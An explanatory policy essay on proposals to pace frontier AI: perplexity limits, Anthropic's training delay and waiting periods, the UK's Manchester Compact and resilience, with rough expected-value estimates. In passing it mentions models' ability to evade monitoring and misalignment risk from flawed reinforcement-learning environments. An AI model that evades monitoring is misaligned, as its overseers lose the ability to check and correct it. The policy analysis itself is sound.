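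False alarms are unavoidable in a cautious system. A trigger that fires at exactly a 5% chance of harm will be unnecessary 19 times out of 20. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, likewise prefer false positives to false negatives when defining which research a limit should cover. The political difficulty is that voters and companies may stop complying after they have seen several triggers fire unnecessarily.

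### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining:

loss = −(average of ln q)

perplexity = e^loss

Here q is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A model that assigns every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that assigns each 50% has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a given perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone.

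OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, endorsed limits on AI capability in a post on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. In the post, they don't specify where the limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

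The measure has several advantages. It has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks became obsolete (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). It is available before a model goes through reinforcement learning, and unlike a compute threshold, it reflects improvements in training methods. For this last reason, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought it much better than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right metric.

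Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but gave three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

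Developers could also worsen a model's perplexity with very little effort and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this, but they might disagree about whether a subtler change was cheating.

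Kaplan still objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and evidence suggests that flawed ones contributed to some of its recent incidents. Kaplan would also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

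Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss does not capture progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force and use them all at once when it ended. They still think the proposal would do some good if a reasonable third party enforced it. That seems right if perplexity is an early trigger for closer inspection, where a false reading would do little harm, but if it were the only limit, developers would have an obvious way around it.

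### Anthropic's delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company did so mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, not in response to a security incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

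The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Research continues during the delay, so the company can start the run with better methods. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence (ASI). Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of their computing power that companies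 use to improve capabilities.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
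| 15% cap on capabilities computing from January 2027 | "Intelligence explosion" | About a year |

Waits have a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's assumptions about how strongly AI speeds up research, so they aren't independent evidence. The ranking is more credible than the exact numbers, because a measure that slows all capabilities research should do more than one that postpones a single training run.

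The two-to-three-day estimate undermines the use of the delay as an example of slowing AI down, but it doesn't show that the delay was pointless. Anthropic wanted time for security and alignment work, and six weeks of that could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The great advantage of a voluntary delay over a law is that it can start immediately, but the company can end it just as quickly. Amodei himself wants governments to have the power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk, including those used only internally.

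### The Manchester Compact

The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). On the day he announced it, Burnham quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute told him that AI was already speeding up AI development but that "how far this goes is highly uncertain" (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

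The Compact suits that uncertainty fairly well because incident reports and independent checks are useful whether or not AI soon improves itself. "Human control" is harder to turn into a rule. Without a test for it, a government could sign the Compact and still let a tired employee approve everything an agent proposes.

A bigger problem is that Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI bill, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) describes. If countries sign an agreement at the end of 2027 and a British law then takes two years, the law will not be in place until the end of 2029. Drafting the bill during the negotiations could save most of a year, and ministers could still amend it to match the final agreement.

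### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that policy should depend so heavily on forecasts of capability. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will end in superintelligence. They prioritise institutional reform and societal resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

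Resilience has the advantage of paying off under many forecasts. Suppose a strict limit on AI development has a net benefit of 20 if progress is very fast and a net cost of 3 if it isn't, while spending the same money on resilience has a net benefit of 8 or 4. If f is the chance of very fast progress, the limit is better only when:

20f − 3(1 − f) > 8f + 4(1 − f), or f > 0.37

Someone who gives very fast progress a 20% chance and someone who gives it 5% should both choose resilience, so they don't have to settle their disagreement first. This is a considerable advantage, because forecasters have often erred in both directions.

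Workplace evidence supports the view that organisations slow the effects of AI. For example, software releases have risen only slightly compared with coding. But slow adoption gives little protection against harm from agents that a developer runs internally, as in the Hugging Face break-in, or from criminals, who need nobody's approval to use agents.

Resilience also takes time to build. A hospital may need years to replace old software, and its defences have to be ready before agents can exploit the flaws. Some losses, such as a large number of deaths, are impossible to recover from. For those, resilience can reduce the chance of harm but can't replace limits on the most dangerous systems.

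### Which policies depend on short timelines

| Policy | Does the case for it depend on very fast progress? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | No | Agents already cause incidents |
| Logs, limited permissions and faster software repairs | No | They reduce harm from today's agents |
| Independent testing and evaluators inside companies | Slightly | They are useful now and supply the measurements that later triggers need |
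| Legal power to block a dangerous model | Partly | It costs little to hold but takes years to create |
| Waiting periods before new models do AI research | Mostly | They matter only if AI greatly speeds up research |
| Caps on perplexity or research computing | Yes | They give up a lot of progress if the danger is distant |
| A pause in AI development | Yes | It gives up the most |

Disagreement about the last rows is about more than dates, and two people with the same forecast could still disagree about a pause. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would require an international agreement.

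Legislators can create the power to block a model long before they know whether they will need it. Suppose creating the power costs 0.1, using it costs 1, and using it on a dangerous model would avert a loss of 20. If tests will reveal the danger in time, the power is worth creating when p × (20 − 1) is more than 0.1, where p is the probability that the model is dangerous. This requires a probability of only about 0.5%. Blocking models without waiting for the tests would require a probability of 5%.
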